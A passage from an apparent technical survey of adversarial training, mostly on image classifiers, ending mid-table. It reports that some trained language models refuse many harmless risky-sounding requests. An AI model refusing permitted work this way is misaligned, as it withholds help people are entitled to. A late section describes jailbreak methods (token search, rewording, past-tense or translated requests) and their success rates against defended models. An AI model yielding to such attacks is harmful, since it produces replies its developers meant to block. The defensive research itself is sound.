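At distance $t$ from the image, the gradient then differs from $g$ by at most $\beta t$. Integrating this bound along the line from $0$ to $\delta$ shows that the linear prediction $h(0)+g^\top\delta$ differs from $h(\delta)$ by at most $\frac{\beta}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2$.

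Let $\delta_1$ be a single step of length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient, and $\delta^*$ the best perturbation in the $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$. No perturbation in the ball has a higher linear prediction than $\delta_1$, so

$$h(\delta^*) \le h(0)+\varepsilon\|g\|_2+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\varepsilon^2, \qquad h(\delta_1)\ge h(0)+\varepsilon\|g\|_2-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\varepsilon^2.$$

Subtracting gives

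$$h(\delta^*)-h(\delta_1)\le\beta\varepsilon^2.$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one step reaches a loss within 0.02 of the maximum in the ball. Halving the radius cuts this bound to a quarter but only halves the increase in loss predicted by the linear approximation.

PGD usually starts at a random point, so this bound does not cover it directly, but a similar one does. Suppose PGD stops at a perturbation where no allowed direction raises the loss to first order. Every other point in the ball is at most $2\varepsilon$ away, so the highest loss in the ball exceeds the loss at that perturbation by at most $\frac{\beta}{2}(2\varepsilon)^2 = 2\beta\varepsilon^2$. In the example, every local maximum is therefore within 0.04 of the highest. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD, they likewise found separate peaks of similar height.

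The universality conjecture therefore holds when the radius is small and the loss is flat. The bound is stronger than the conjecture because it also limits gradient-free attacks and exact solvers.

The guarantee weakens quickly at the radii that researchers use. For the $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the one-step gap is $0.25\beta$. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255 can have an $\ell_2$ length of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d} = 1.74$, so the same argument for one signed step gives a gap of $\beta d\varepsilon^2$, or about $3.0\beta$. With $\beta = 2$ that is 6.0, which is too large to be useful because a loss of 2.30 already guarantees an error. Reducing the $\ell_\infty$ gap to 0.02 would take a $\beta$ of about 0.007.

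A small gap in loss can also separate a correct answer from a wrong one. To rule out errors, one can apply the argument to the score difference between the correct class and each wrong class. $\beta$ then limits how fast the gradient of that difference changes. If the best single step leaves the difference above $\beta\varepsilon^2$, no perturbation in the ball can bring it to zero. This is a certificate if $\beta$ is a proven bound. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives such bounds layer by layer. If no layer can stretch distances, the network's bound is the sum of its layers' bounds. The paper also proposes penalizing the bound during training.

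### Why rectified linear units break the assumption

A ReLU network has no finite $\beta$ in general, because its gradient jumps at the kink between two linear pieces.

One input value is enough to show the damage. Let the loss be

$$h(\delta) = 0.1\,\delta + 10\max(0,\,-\delta-0.05)$$

with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At the original input the gradient is 0.1 and the second derivative is zero, so the loss looks perfectly flat. A gradient step goes to $+0.1$, where the loss is 0.01. At $-0.1$, beyond the kink, the loss is 0.49.

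Smooth activation functions such as softplus, $\log(1+e^s)$, avoid the jump in slope. The slope of softplus changes at a rate of at most 1/4. The sharper version $\log(1+e^{ks})/k$ is closer to a ReLU, but its slope can change $k$ times as fast, so a network that closely approximates ReLUs has a large $\beta$ and a weak guarantee.

The alternative is to measure how far the loss departs from linearity over the whole perturbation set, kinks included. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define

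$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left|h(\delta)-h(0)-g^\top\delta\right|.$$

If we replace $\frac{\beta}{2}\varepsilon^2$ with $\gamma$ in the derivation, we find that one signed step comes within $2\gamma$ of the true maximum. This bound only requires a gradient at the original image, with no limit on how fast the gradient changes, so it can apply to a ReLU network.

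### How flat PGD training makes the loss

Qin and colleagues measured $\gamma$ on the training images of a wide CIFAR-10 network at radius 8/255, varying the number of PGD steps used in training. They then attacked each network with a separate search for every wrong class:

| PGD steps in training | Size of γ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | around 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
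| 2 | around 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | around 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | around 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | around 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

With $\gamma$ at 0.1, one step would be at most 0.2 below the highest loss. With $\gamma$ at 10, the bound is 20 and says nothing. The jump between two and four steps matches the jump in accuracy. (*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) likewise links catastrophic overfitting to a large error in the linear approximation.)

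This evidence is partly circular, however. Computing $\gamma$ exactly means finding a maximum over the perturbation set, which is as hard as the attack itself. Qin and colleagues instead estimated it with 50 steps of PGD, so their figures are lower bounds. If PGD misses a narrow peak in the loss, it may well miss the departure from linearity there too.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured curvature by comparing gradients a short but finite distance apart, because second derivatives at a single point miss the kinks. They took an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and continued its training for 20 epochs on adversarial examples from DeepFool, another gradient attack. Averaged over 100 test images, the curvature fell strongly. They also compared attacks at radius 4/255:

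| Network | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

The gap between one-step and twenty-step attacks fell from 37.8 points to 4.1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note the paradox that the fine-tuned network is more robust yet easier to attack, meaning that a simple attack does nearly as well as a complex one. At 8/255, twice the radius, the gap on the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues was about ten points. The two networks were trained differently, but the curvature bound would suggest a wider gap at a larger radius.

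On ImageNet, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) found that adversarial training with three PGD steps reduced the error of linear interpolation between nearby inputs by about two orders of magnitude, to an average of $8.2\times10^{-6}$ over 10,000 validation images. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the inputs were random points around each image. Random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out, so the loss can be flat between these points and still curve sharply in the direction an attacker takes. The standard deviation was also six times the average, so some images had far larger errors than most.

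### Training for flatness directly

If flatness makes attacks easy to compute, a trainer could ask for it directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first worked out how curvature affects the distance to the nearest error. They treat the loss as exactly quadratic near the image. Let $c$ be the rise in loss needed for an error and $\nu$ the largest curvature in any direction. The smallest $\ell_2$ perturbation $r^*$ that causes an error then satisfies

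$$\|r^*\|_2 \ge \frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}}-1\right).$$

With $c = 1$ and a gradient of length 1, the guaranteed distance is 1 when there is no curvature, 0.5 when $\nu = 4$ and 0.33 when $\nu = 12$. So low curvature helps the defender as well as the person testing the defence.

Their curvature regularization, CURE, adds a penalty proportional to

$$\|\nabla h(rz)-\nabla h(0)\|_2^2,$$

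where $z$ is a direction in which the loss tends to curve sharply and $r$ a small distance. CURE trains on no adversarial examples at all. On a wide CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 it raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0.0% to 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for PGD training. On a smaller network the figures were 36.3% and 43.7%. Lower curvature thus seems to account for most of the benefit of adversarial training, although the paper's claim that CURE is "on par" with it is generous.

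Qin and colleagues penalize $\gamma$ itself, together with the change in loss that the gradient predicts at the point of worst non-linearity. They call this local linearity regularization (LLR). They used softplus activations because the method assumes a smooth loss. Their comparison on a wide CIFAR-10 network used two attacks, one on the margin and a stronger one that searches for each wrong class:

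| Training (softplus network) | Attack on the margin | Search for each wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| CURE | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| LLR | 54.95% | 52.81% |

The stronger attack lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy by 5.5 points and the LLR network's by 2.1. Qin and colleagues suggest that standard PGD training may leave some gradient masking. AutoAttack later did not lower the LLR network's reported accuracy.

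Flatness also saves computation in training. With a penalty on $\gamma$ alone and two gradient steps per update, a CIFAR-10 network reached 44.50% under the strongest attack, while adversarial training with two steps reached zero. On ImageNet at 4/255, LLR with two steps took 7 hours and reached 47.00%, while PGD training with 30 steps took 36 hours and reached 39.70%. (The ImageNet figures come from 1,000 images and the weaker of the two attacks, because searching for each of 1,000 classes took too long.)

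### A penalty that leaves only one maximum

Another way to make the attack solvable is to change the attacker's problem. Sinha and colleagues (2018), whom Li and colleagues credit with relating adversarial training to distributionally robust optimization, charge the attacker for the size of the perturbation instead of imposing a fixed limit. In the simplest version the attacker maximizes

$$h(\delta)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2.$$

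If the gradient of $h$ changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, the loss can curve upwards by at most $\beta$ in any direction, while the penalty curves downwards by $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, their sum curves downwards everywhere by at least $\lambda-\beta$. It is therefore strongly concave, so gradient ascent can stop only at its single maximum.

With a step size of $1/\lambda$, each update replaces the perturbation $\delta$ with $\nabla h(\delta)/\lambda$. This shrinks the distance between any two perturbations by a factor of at least $\lambda/\beta$. For $\beta = 2$ and $\lambda = 4$, every step at least halves the distance to the maximum, and ten steps reduce it to less than a thousandth of its starting value.

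The solution also solves the problem with a fixed limit on perturbation length, for one particular radius. If the maximum has length 0.1, no perturbation of length 0.1 or less has a higher loss, since its penalty would be no larger and its penalized loss would exceed the maximum. But the attacker can't choose that radius freely, because $\delta = \nabla h(\delta)/\lambda$ at the maximum, so a large penalty means a small perturbation. The guarantee again covers small perturbations or flat losses.

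By the same reasoning, PGD with a fixed $\ell_2$ limit can't get stuck at a suboptimal perturbation if the gradient at the original image is longer than $2\beta\varepsilon$, or 0.4 in the running example. The gradient is then longer than $\beta\varepsilon$ throughout the ball, so PGD can settle only on the surface, at a point where $\nabla h(\delta) = \lambda\delta$ with $\lambda$ greater than $\beta$. That point is the single maximum of the penalized problem, and therefore the best perturbation in the ball. Deep networks need not meet this condition. Mądry and colleagues found many separate peaks around each image, although they searched in $\ell_\infty$. For ReLU networks, no penalty is large enough to give the guarantee, because $\beta$ is infinite.

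### Measuring whether an attack has finished

Someone running PGD on a real network rarely knows $\beta$, but can check whether the attack has reached a stopping point. The length of the gradient is a poor test, since at the edge of the perturbation set a good attack may stop where the gradient is still large. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proposes the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which asks how much further the loss could rise if it were linear around the current image $x^k$:

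$$c(x^k)=\max_{x'\in x+S}\left\langle x'-x^k,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^k,y)\right\rangle.$$

For an $\ell_\infty$ set, as *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) writes out, this equals

$$c(x^k)=\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1-\left\langle x^k-x,\nabla_x L\right\rangle,$$

where $x$ is the original image and the gradient is the one at $x^k$. The value is never negative. It is zero if the gradient vanishes, or if every pixel is already at the end of its interval that the gradient favours.

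For example, let $\varepsilon = 0.03$, with a gradient of $(2, -1)$ at the perturbation $(0.03, 0.01)$. The first term is 0.09 and the second is 0.05, so the measure is 0.04. If the loss is linear, the first pixel is already at its optimal value, and moving the second down to its optimal value of −0.03 would raise the loss by 0.04.

How much the measure proves depends on curvature. If the loss is concave in $\delta$, the true maximum is at most $c$ above the current loss. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ and the set is an $\ell_2$ ball, the earlier argument gives

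$$h(\delta^*)\le h(\delta^k)+c(x^k)+2\beta\varepsilon^2.$$

PGD can miss the maximum loss because it stops before converging or because it converges to the wrong local maximum. The convergence measure detects only the first error, so it can be zero even when a much higher maximum exists elsewhere. It can also be zero at every step for a network with masked gradients, because the computed gradient is zero.

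However, a high value can be a warning sign of a rugged loss surface. The TRADES paper interprets poor convergence this way and supports the interpretation with an argument for an input that is a single number. If the steps add up to more than $\varepsilon$ and the gradient never changes direction, PGD starting at the original input reaches the end of the interval and the measure is zero. A positive value therefore means that the gradient changed direction along the way.

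### Convergence theorems for adversarial training

These results all concern an attack on fixed weights. Theorems about training must also account for how the weights change, and they get around the difficulty of the attack in different ways.

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, allow any attack $A$ that stays inside the perturbation set. Let $L_A$ be the average training loss under that attack and $L_*$ the loss under the strongest possible one. For a very wide ReLU network whose weights stay close to their starting values, they prove that with high probability

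$$\min_{t\le T}L_A(\theta_t)\le\min_{\theta\in B}L_*(\theta)+\eta,$$

where $B$ is the set of nearby weights and $\eta$ the accuracy required. The proof works because such a network is almost linear in its weights, even though it isn't linear in its inputs.

The left side of this inequality is the trained network's loss under $A$ alone, while the right side is the worst-case loss of the best network. The theorem holds even if $A$ leaves every image unchanged, but then it guarantees only a low loss on unperturbed images. Gao and colleagues say in a remark that training with PGD guarantees a network that PGD can't successfully attack. In their abstract, they go further and conclude that adversarial training "finds a robust classifier", which follows only if the training attack is close to the strongest.

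The required width is also far larger than the widths used in practice. It must be at least of order $R^9H^{16}/\eta^7$, where $H$ is the number of layers and $R$ sets how far the weights may move. For ten layers, $R = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, that is $10^{23}$ units per layer, up to a constant factor. Showing that a robust network exists among the nearby weights generally requires a width that grows exponentially with the number of input values.

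Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed that exponential for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They scale every image to length 1 and assume any two training images are at least $s$ apart. For an $\ell_2$ attack of radius $\rho$, the required width is polynomial in the number of input values and in $(n/\eta)^{1/\gamma}$, where $n$ is the number of training images and $\gamma = s(s-2\rho)$.

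The exponent rises steeply as the distance between images shrinks. At $\rho = 0.05$, it is 1.1 for a distance of 1 and 16.7 for a distance of 0.3. With 50,000 images and $\eta = 0.1$, this increases the expression from about two million to about $10^{95}$. Zhang and colleagues checked the distances for 500 CIFAR-10 images and argue that only a small fraction are very close to another image. Their conclusion again applies only to the loss under the training attack on training images.

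### A theorem about PGD itself

In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) analyse the PGD attack on a two-class network with one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, which output $\max(as, s)$ on input $s$ for some $a$ between 0 and 1. They replace the attacker's usual cross-entropy loss, $\log(1+e^{-z})$, with its reflected version, $-\log(1+e^{z})$, where $z$ is the correct label times the network's output.

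With two classes, both losses rise exactly when $z$ falls, so they have the same best perturbation, but their slopes differ in size. When $z = 5$, the slope is 0.007 for cross-entropy and 0.993 for the reflected loss, so an attack that uses the gradient's size makes much faster progress with the reflected loss when the network is confident. The difference would not affect PGD with signed steps, which ignores the gradient's size. In the paper's experiments, reflecting the loss had no significant effect on the trained network's test performance.

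The theorem assumes that some perturbation within the $\ell_2$ radius $\varepsilon$ causes an error by a sufficient margin. Let $p^*$ be the probability of the wrong class there, and $p_T$ the probability of the wrong class at the perturbation that PGD returns after $T$ steps of size $\eta$. If the steps are small enough, then

$$p^*\le 2p_T+\frac{4\varepsilon^2}{\eta T}.$$

Given enough steps, PGD gives the wrong class at least half the probability that the best attack would, but that may not be enough to cause a misclassification. If the best attack gives the wrong class a probability of 60%, the theorem guarantees only 30%, at which the classifier's answer is still correct.

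The "sufficient margin" is a more serious limit. With the paper's standard scaling and normalized weights, the best attack must push $z$ to $-2\varepsilon(1-a)$ or lower. A perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ can change the network's output by at most $\varepsilon$, so before the attack $z$ was at most $-\varepsilon(1-2a)$, which is negative whenever $a$ is below 1/2. For the small values of $a$ typical of leaky ReLUs, such as 0.01, the theorem covers only inputs that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

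Mianjy and Arora also prove that training succeeds from any bounded starting weights and at any width if a linear classifier separates the classes by more than the attack radius. The number of updates grows as the inverse square of the difference between that margin and the radius. Unlike the results for very wide networks, this guarantee applies to new inputs. But it counts only attacks that succeed by the same sufficient margin, so for $a$ below 1/2 it guarantees no more than low ordinary error. When $a = 1$, the network is linear and the margin requirement disappears, so the result is a full robustness guarantee.

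More recent theory has not closed the gap. Zhao's July 2026 monograph still describes PGD training as an approximation to minimizing the worst-case loss, not an exact solution of the inner maximization. According to the monograph, the quality of the result depends on the strength of the attack, the number of restarts, the shape of the perturbation set and the network's capacity.

### Hardness of the min-max problem

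Even with a perfect attack, the outer problem would not be easy. Liu and colleagues derived how jumps in the training gradient affect stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training on a smooth loss approaches a point where the gradient is zero. For adversarial training, they could show only that large gradients become rare, where "large" is measured on a scale proportional to $\varepsilon$. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, gradients late in training were larger when $\varepsilon$ was larger.

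Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2021) showed that finding even an approximate local min-max point, where neither player can gain much by a small move, is PPAD-complete for general smooth functions. PPAD is a class of problems that includes computing Nash equilibria, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for its hardest members. Their proof needs constraints under which one player's choice limits what the other may do, so it doesn't cover adversarial training, where the allowed perturbations don't depend on the weights.

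Independent constraints do not make the problem easy in general. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2025) proved PPAD-hardness when each player chooses from a separate set, even when those sets are cubes, the shape of an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation set. But this result concerns the worst functions in a broad class, and trained networks may be much easier. Adversarial training also has a different goal, to find weights with a low worst-case loss, and these need not form a local min-max point with any single perturbation.

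Zhao describes a hardness result closer to learning. For some problems, a robust classifier exists, the data are enough to identify it, and an efficient algorithm can learn an ordinary classifier, but no efficient algorithm that uses only estimated averages of the data can find the robust one. The result also concerns specially constructed problems, not photographs.

### The conditions and their status

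For the networks that researchers use, the conditions stand as follows:

| Condition | What it would give | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is linear across the perturbation set | With two classes, one signed step finds the exact worst case | Measured: a fair approximation after PGD training at small radii |
| The gradient changes at a rate of at most β | Every point where PGD settles is within 2βε² of the best (ℓ2) | Proved for smooth networks with computed bounds; false for ReLU networks in general |
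| The linearity error γ is small | One signed step is within 2γ of the best | Measured, but only with PGD as the measuring tool |
| FOSC is near zero | PGD has finished its local climb | Measured: anyone can compute it for a given perturbation |
| The penalty on perturbations exceeds β | The attack has a single maximum | Assumed; impossible for ReLU networks in general |
| The training attack is close to the strongest | Low loss under that attack means low worst-case loss | Assumed |
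| The network is extremely wide and its weights stay near their starting values | Training reaches a low loss under its own attack | Assumed; networks in use are far narrower |
| Training images are well separated | A polynomial width is enough for one hidden layer | Measured on 500 CIFAR-10 images |
| A linear classifier separates the classes by more than the radius | Training a linear model gives robustness on new inputs | Assumed; unrealistic for photographs |

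## Larger perturbations, other norms and text

The universality conjecture is about attacks with the same budget, including the same perturbation set. An attack that succeeds by exceeding the training radius, switching to another norm or rotating the image therefore doesn't refute it. But real attackers don't have to stay within the limits used in training, so the model's robustness outside them also matters.

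### Beyond the training radius

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on their finished networks at a range of radii. At smaller radii than the one used in training, accuracy was as high as at the training radius or higher. This is what one would expect, because the smaller perturbation set lies inside the larger one. (Measured accuracy can break the rule if an attack misses errors at the larger radius, as happened with the collapsed network of Teymourian and colleagues.)

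On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the training radius of 0.3. The brightness thresholds the network learned probably explain this, because an attacker with a radius of 0.35 can push several hundred black pixels past the lower threshold at once.

PGD itself found the errors beyond 0.3, so the drop in accuracy is not evidence that another gradient attack does better. It does show that the claim about defence is narrow, because a network can withstand nearly every attack at the radius it was trained on and fail at a slightly larger one.

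### Why robustness in one norm says little about another

The $\ell_\infty$ perturbation set is a cube, and the $\ell_2$ set is a ball. For any perturbation of $d$ values,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty.$$

By the left inequality, a cube that extends $\varepsilon$ in each direction contains the $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$. This is the largest ball with the same centre that fits in the cube, because any larger one includes perturbations that change a single value by more than $\varepsilon$. The corners of the cube are farther away, at an $\ell_2$ distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ from the centre. For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072 and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55, so the corners are about 55 times as far from the centre as the middle of each face.

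A proof that a CIFAR-10 network is safe on an image at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 covers $\ell_2$ perturbations only up to length 0.031, about a sixteenth of the usual $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5. To cover that radius, the $\ell_\infty$ radius would also have to be 0.5, which would let an attacker turn any image grey. Conversely, a proof for an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 covers $\ell_\infty$ perturbations only up to $0.5/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.009$, or about 2.3/255, which is less than a third of 8/255.

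These are worst cases, and many perturbations belong to both sets. An $\ell_2$ perturbation of length 0.5 that changes all 3,072 values equally changes each by only 0.009, well inside the cube. If the same length is spread equally over fewer than about 254 values, the perturbation falls outside the cube. An $\ell_\infty$-trained network may therefore resist many $\ell_2$ attacks, but this overlap does not guarantee that it resists attacks concentrated on a few values.

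### Measured accuracy in other norms

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* tested this on CIFAR-10. It trained the same architecture against PGD in different norms, then attacked 1,000 test images with a mixture of gradient-based and gradient-free methods. An image counts as robust in a norm only if every attack in that norm failed:

| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞, radius 0.03 | ℓ2, radius 0.5 | ℓ1, radius 12 | All three |
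|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ PGD | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 PGD | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 PGD | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Union of the three (MSD) | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The $\ell_\infty$-trained network did almost as well under $\ell_2$ attacks as the network trained against them, but its accuracy under $\ell_1$ attacks was only 16.0%. An $\ell_1$ radius of 12 lets the attacker change twelve values by the full range from 0 to 1, which is more than thirty times the $\ell_\infty$ limit for each value. This perturbation is also far outside the $\ell_2$ set, because its $\ell_2$ length is about 3.5.

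The $\ell_1$-trained network is a worse sign for PGD training, because it failed against attacks in the norm it was trained on. It resisted $\ell_1$ PGD reasonably well, but was vulnerable to gradient-free attacks that use only the network's predicted labels. The training attack had caused gradient masking, on a dataset where Tramèr and Boneh had not found it. The restart experiments behind the conjecture all used $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and this result is a reason to test their conclusion before extending it to PGD in other norms.

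The $\ell_2$ results that Mądry and colleagues reported for their MNIST network have a similar weakness. The network kept quite good accuracy up to an $\ell_2$ radius of 4.5, where the altered digits could confuse a person. But they measured this with PGD, which the network's thresholds make unreliable in $\ell_2$. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* tested an $\ell_\infty$-trained network of the same design with a wider set of attacks and found 13.6% accuracy at a radius of only 2.

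### Training on several norms

The network in the last row of the table was trained on the union of the three sets, using a version of PGD called multi steepest descent (MSD). At each step, MSD takes the gradient at the current perturbation and computes three possible moves. The $\ell_\infty$ move changes every pixel value by the same amount, the $\ell_2$ move changes each in proportion to its gradient, and the $\ell_1$ move changes only the few values with the largest gradients. MSD projects each result back into its own set and keeps the one with the highest loss, so the norm can change from step to step.

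Compared with $\ell_\infty$ training, MSD raised accuracy against all three norms from 15.6% to 47.0%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only slightly on unaltered images, by 2.2 points, and under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, by 2.7 points. A simpler method, which runs a separate PGD attack in each norm and trains on all the results, reached 40.6% against all three norms.

On MNIST, MSD reduced accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks much more, from 90.3% to 62.7%, while raising accuracy against the union from 3.7% to 58.4%. The MSD-trained network had fewer of the thresholds that protect against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

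Success also depended on the training settings. When the experimenters searched over these settings on MNIST, about 40% of the MSD networks exceeded 50% accuracy against the union. Only 10% of the networks trained on the worst of three separate PGD attacks exceeded even 40%.

### Attacks that training did not foresee

Training against a union of attacks covers only the attacks included in it. An MNIST network trained against $\ell_2$ PGD had 69.2% accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks of radius 2, but 0.4% under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 0.3. The corners of that $\ell_\infty$ cube have an $\ell_2$ length of 8.4, so training had not prepared the network for them.

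Rotations and shifts lie outside all of these sets. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel leaves it as legible as before but turns some black pixels at the edge of a stroke white, a change of up to 1.0 where $\ell_\infty$ training allowed 0.3. Neither PGD nor an exact verifier at radius 0.3 checks the shifted image. Tramèr and Boneh had to train against rotations and shifts as a separate attack.

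### From pixels to tokens

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. Developers are most concerned about attacks called jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce a harmful reply it would normally refuse.

A language model is differentiable in its token embeddings, so an attacker can compute gradients for them. But a small step along the gradient usually ends at a point that doesn't match any token's embedding, so the attacker can't enter it as text and has to choose among whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ ways to append 20 of them to a prompt. Gradients can suggest promising replacements, but the attacker still has to test them, and many successful attacks reword the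 request without using gradients.

Searching over tokens takes a lot of compute. One standard method evaluates the model about 2,570 times for each adversarial prompt, which is impractical to repeat at every training step. In 2024, researchers therefore returned to PGD and trained models against attacks that could use embeddings that don't correspond to any text.

### Adversarial training on embeddings and activations

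Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, gave every token $v_i$ in a harmful prompt its own perturbation $\delta_i$, with $\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon$. The attack repeats the update

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\left(\delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid E(x)+\delta^t)\big)\right),$$

where $E(x)$ is the list of embeddings, $\hat{y}$ a particular harmful reply and $\Pi$ the return to the perturbation set. After ten steps, the trainer adjusts the weights to make a refusal more likely and $\hat{y}$ less likely at the perturbed embeddings. A second set of ordinary conversations keeps the model useful. This is continuous adversarial training, or CAT.

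Making an adversarial example for CAT takes 20 passes through the model, less than a hundredth of the number the token search needs. In tests on 40 harmful prompts, models also resisted attacks made of real tokens much better after CAT, but an attack that rewords the prompt still often succeeded on two of the five models.

Xhonneux and colleagues concluded that robustness to continuous attacks carries over to discrete ones. Part of their evidence is a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the continuous attack and its loss under the token search. A correlation that high with their reported p-value of 0.0075 implies a sample of only about four models, and all of them were versions of one small model.

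Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its input embeddings. Casper and colleagues proposed it in 2024, and Sheshadri and colleagues later adapted it to target particular harmful behaviour. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the trainer doesn't need to find a prompt that causes the failure. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tested its version of the method only on classifiers built from language models and left free-form text for later.

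Xhonneux and colleagues use small embedding balls, with a radius $\varepsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average length of an embedding. Two embeddings of average length that point in unrelated directions are 1.41 times that length apart, or 14 to 28 times the radius. Related words may be closer together, but a typical ball probably contains no token except the original. Attacks that add tokens are outside the perturbation set because they change the number of embeddings. Any resistance to token attacks is therefore an empirical finding that the conjecture doesn't predict.

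Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer the first theory of why adversarial training in embedding space protects against attacks on a model's input. They prove an upper bound on the model's error under such attacks, and the bound falls as the radius of the training perturbations grows. The proof is for a simplified linear transformer that solves linear regression problems. Its inputs are lists of real numbers, so the theory doesn't account for the discreteness of text.

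### How these models fared in later tests

*MixAT* (2025) attacked models trained with CAT in several ways, using 40 harmful prompts. The table gives the share of prompts on which an attack succeeded, so lower is better. The last two columns count a prompt as broken if any of seven kinds of test broke it:

| Model | Token search: undefended, CAT | Rewording: undefended, CAT | Any attack: CAT | Any attack: MixAT |
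|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 85.0%, 12.5% | 97.5%, 55.0% | 67.5% | 15.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 47.5%, 7.5% | 67.5%, 70.0% | 82.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0%, 5.0% | 82.5%, 72.5% | 92.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.0%, 12.5% | 97.5%, 65.0% | 82.5% | 7.5% |

CAT greatly reduced the success of the gradient-guided token search. It was much less effective against rewording by another language model, and made no difference to that attack on Llama3-8B. Each prompt accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences aren't meaningful. For models with latent adversarial training, at least one attack succeeded on 40% to 97.5% of prompts.

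*MixAT* also applied the same test to a Zephyr model that Xhonneux and colleagues had released. The rewording attack succeeded 42.5% of the time, compared with the 10% that Xhonneux and colleagues had reported. The two evaluations may have differed in their prompts, attack settings or judge of harmfulness, but the gap shows how much a language model's measured robustness can depend on the test.

MixAT, the method in the last column, rewords each harmful prompt before applying the continuous attack, so the small balls surround many versions of a request instead of one. But some of its robustness comes from refusing too much. The undefended models complied with about 99% of 250 harmless requests that sound risky, while the MixAT models complied with 40% to 74% and the CAT models with 42% to 52%.

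These success rates are lower bounds on what a determined attacker could do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that evaluation has gone backwards since the work on images, because researchers do not test most language-model defences against strong attacks adapted to them.

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models can still fail when someone puts a request in the past tense or translates it. They distinguish between failing to find the worst perturbation near a training prompt, which is the problem PGD addresses, and training on prompts that cover too little of the language. They attribute the failures to the second problem. Xhonneux and colleagues had already noticed an example of it, in which their models refused requests phrased like the training data but answered the same requests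 in another style.

Hu and colleagues use a second model to generate varied prompts that fit a given harmful reply, then run the continuous attack on those prompts. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods. They also prove that training on generated prompts approximates training on real ones if the two have nearly the same distribution, but that condition is hard to check.

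### Overconfident text classifiers

Masked gradients also occur in text models. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* trained classifiers to tell positive from negative film reviews, then attacked them by swapping words or characters. Some versions of adversarial training rescaled the gradients used to update the weights, which made the classifiers almost 100% confident in nearly every answer. These classifiers also looked two to three times as robust.

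The robustness was an illusion. An attack on text tries out changes and keeps those that lower the probability of the correct class. If that probability stays at almost 1 whatever the attacker changes, the search has nothing to follow. As with overconfident image classifiers, the remedy is to divide the class scores by a constant. The attacker chooses one that makes the confidence match the classifier's real accuracy, searches on the rescaled copy and submits the resulting text to the original:

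| Training | Accuracy under attack | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.8% | not needed |
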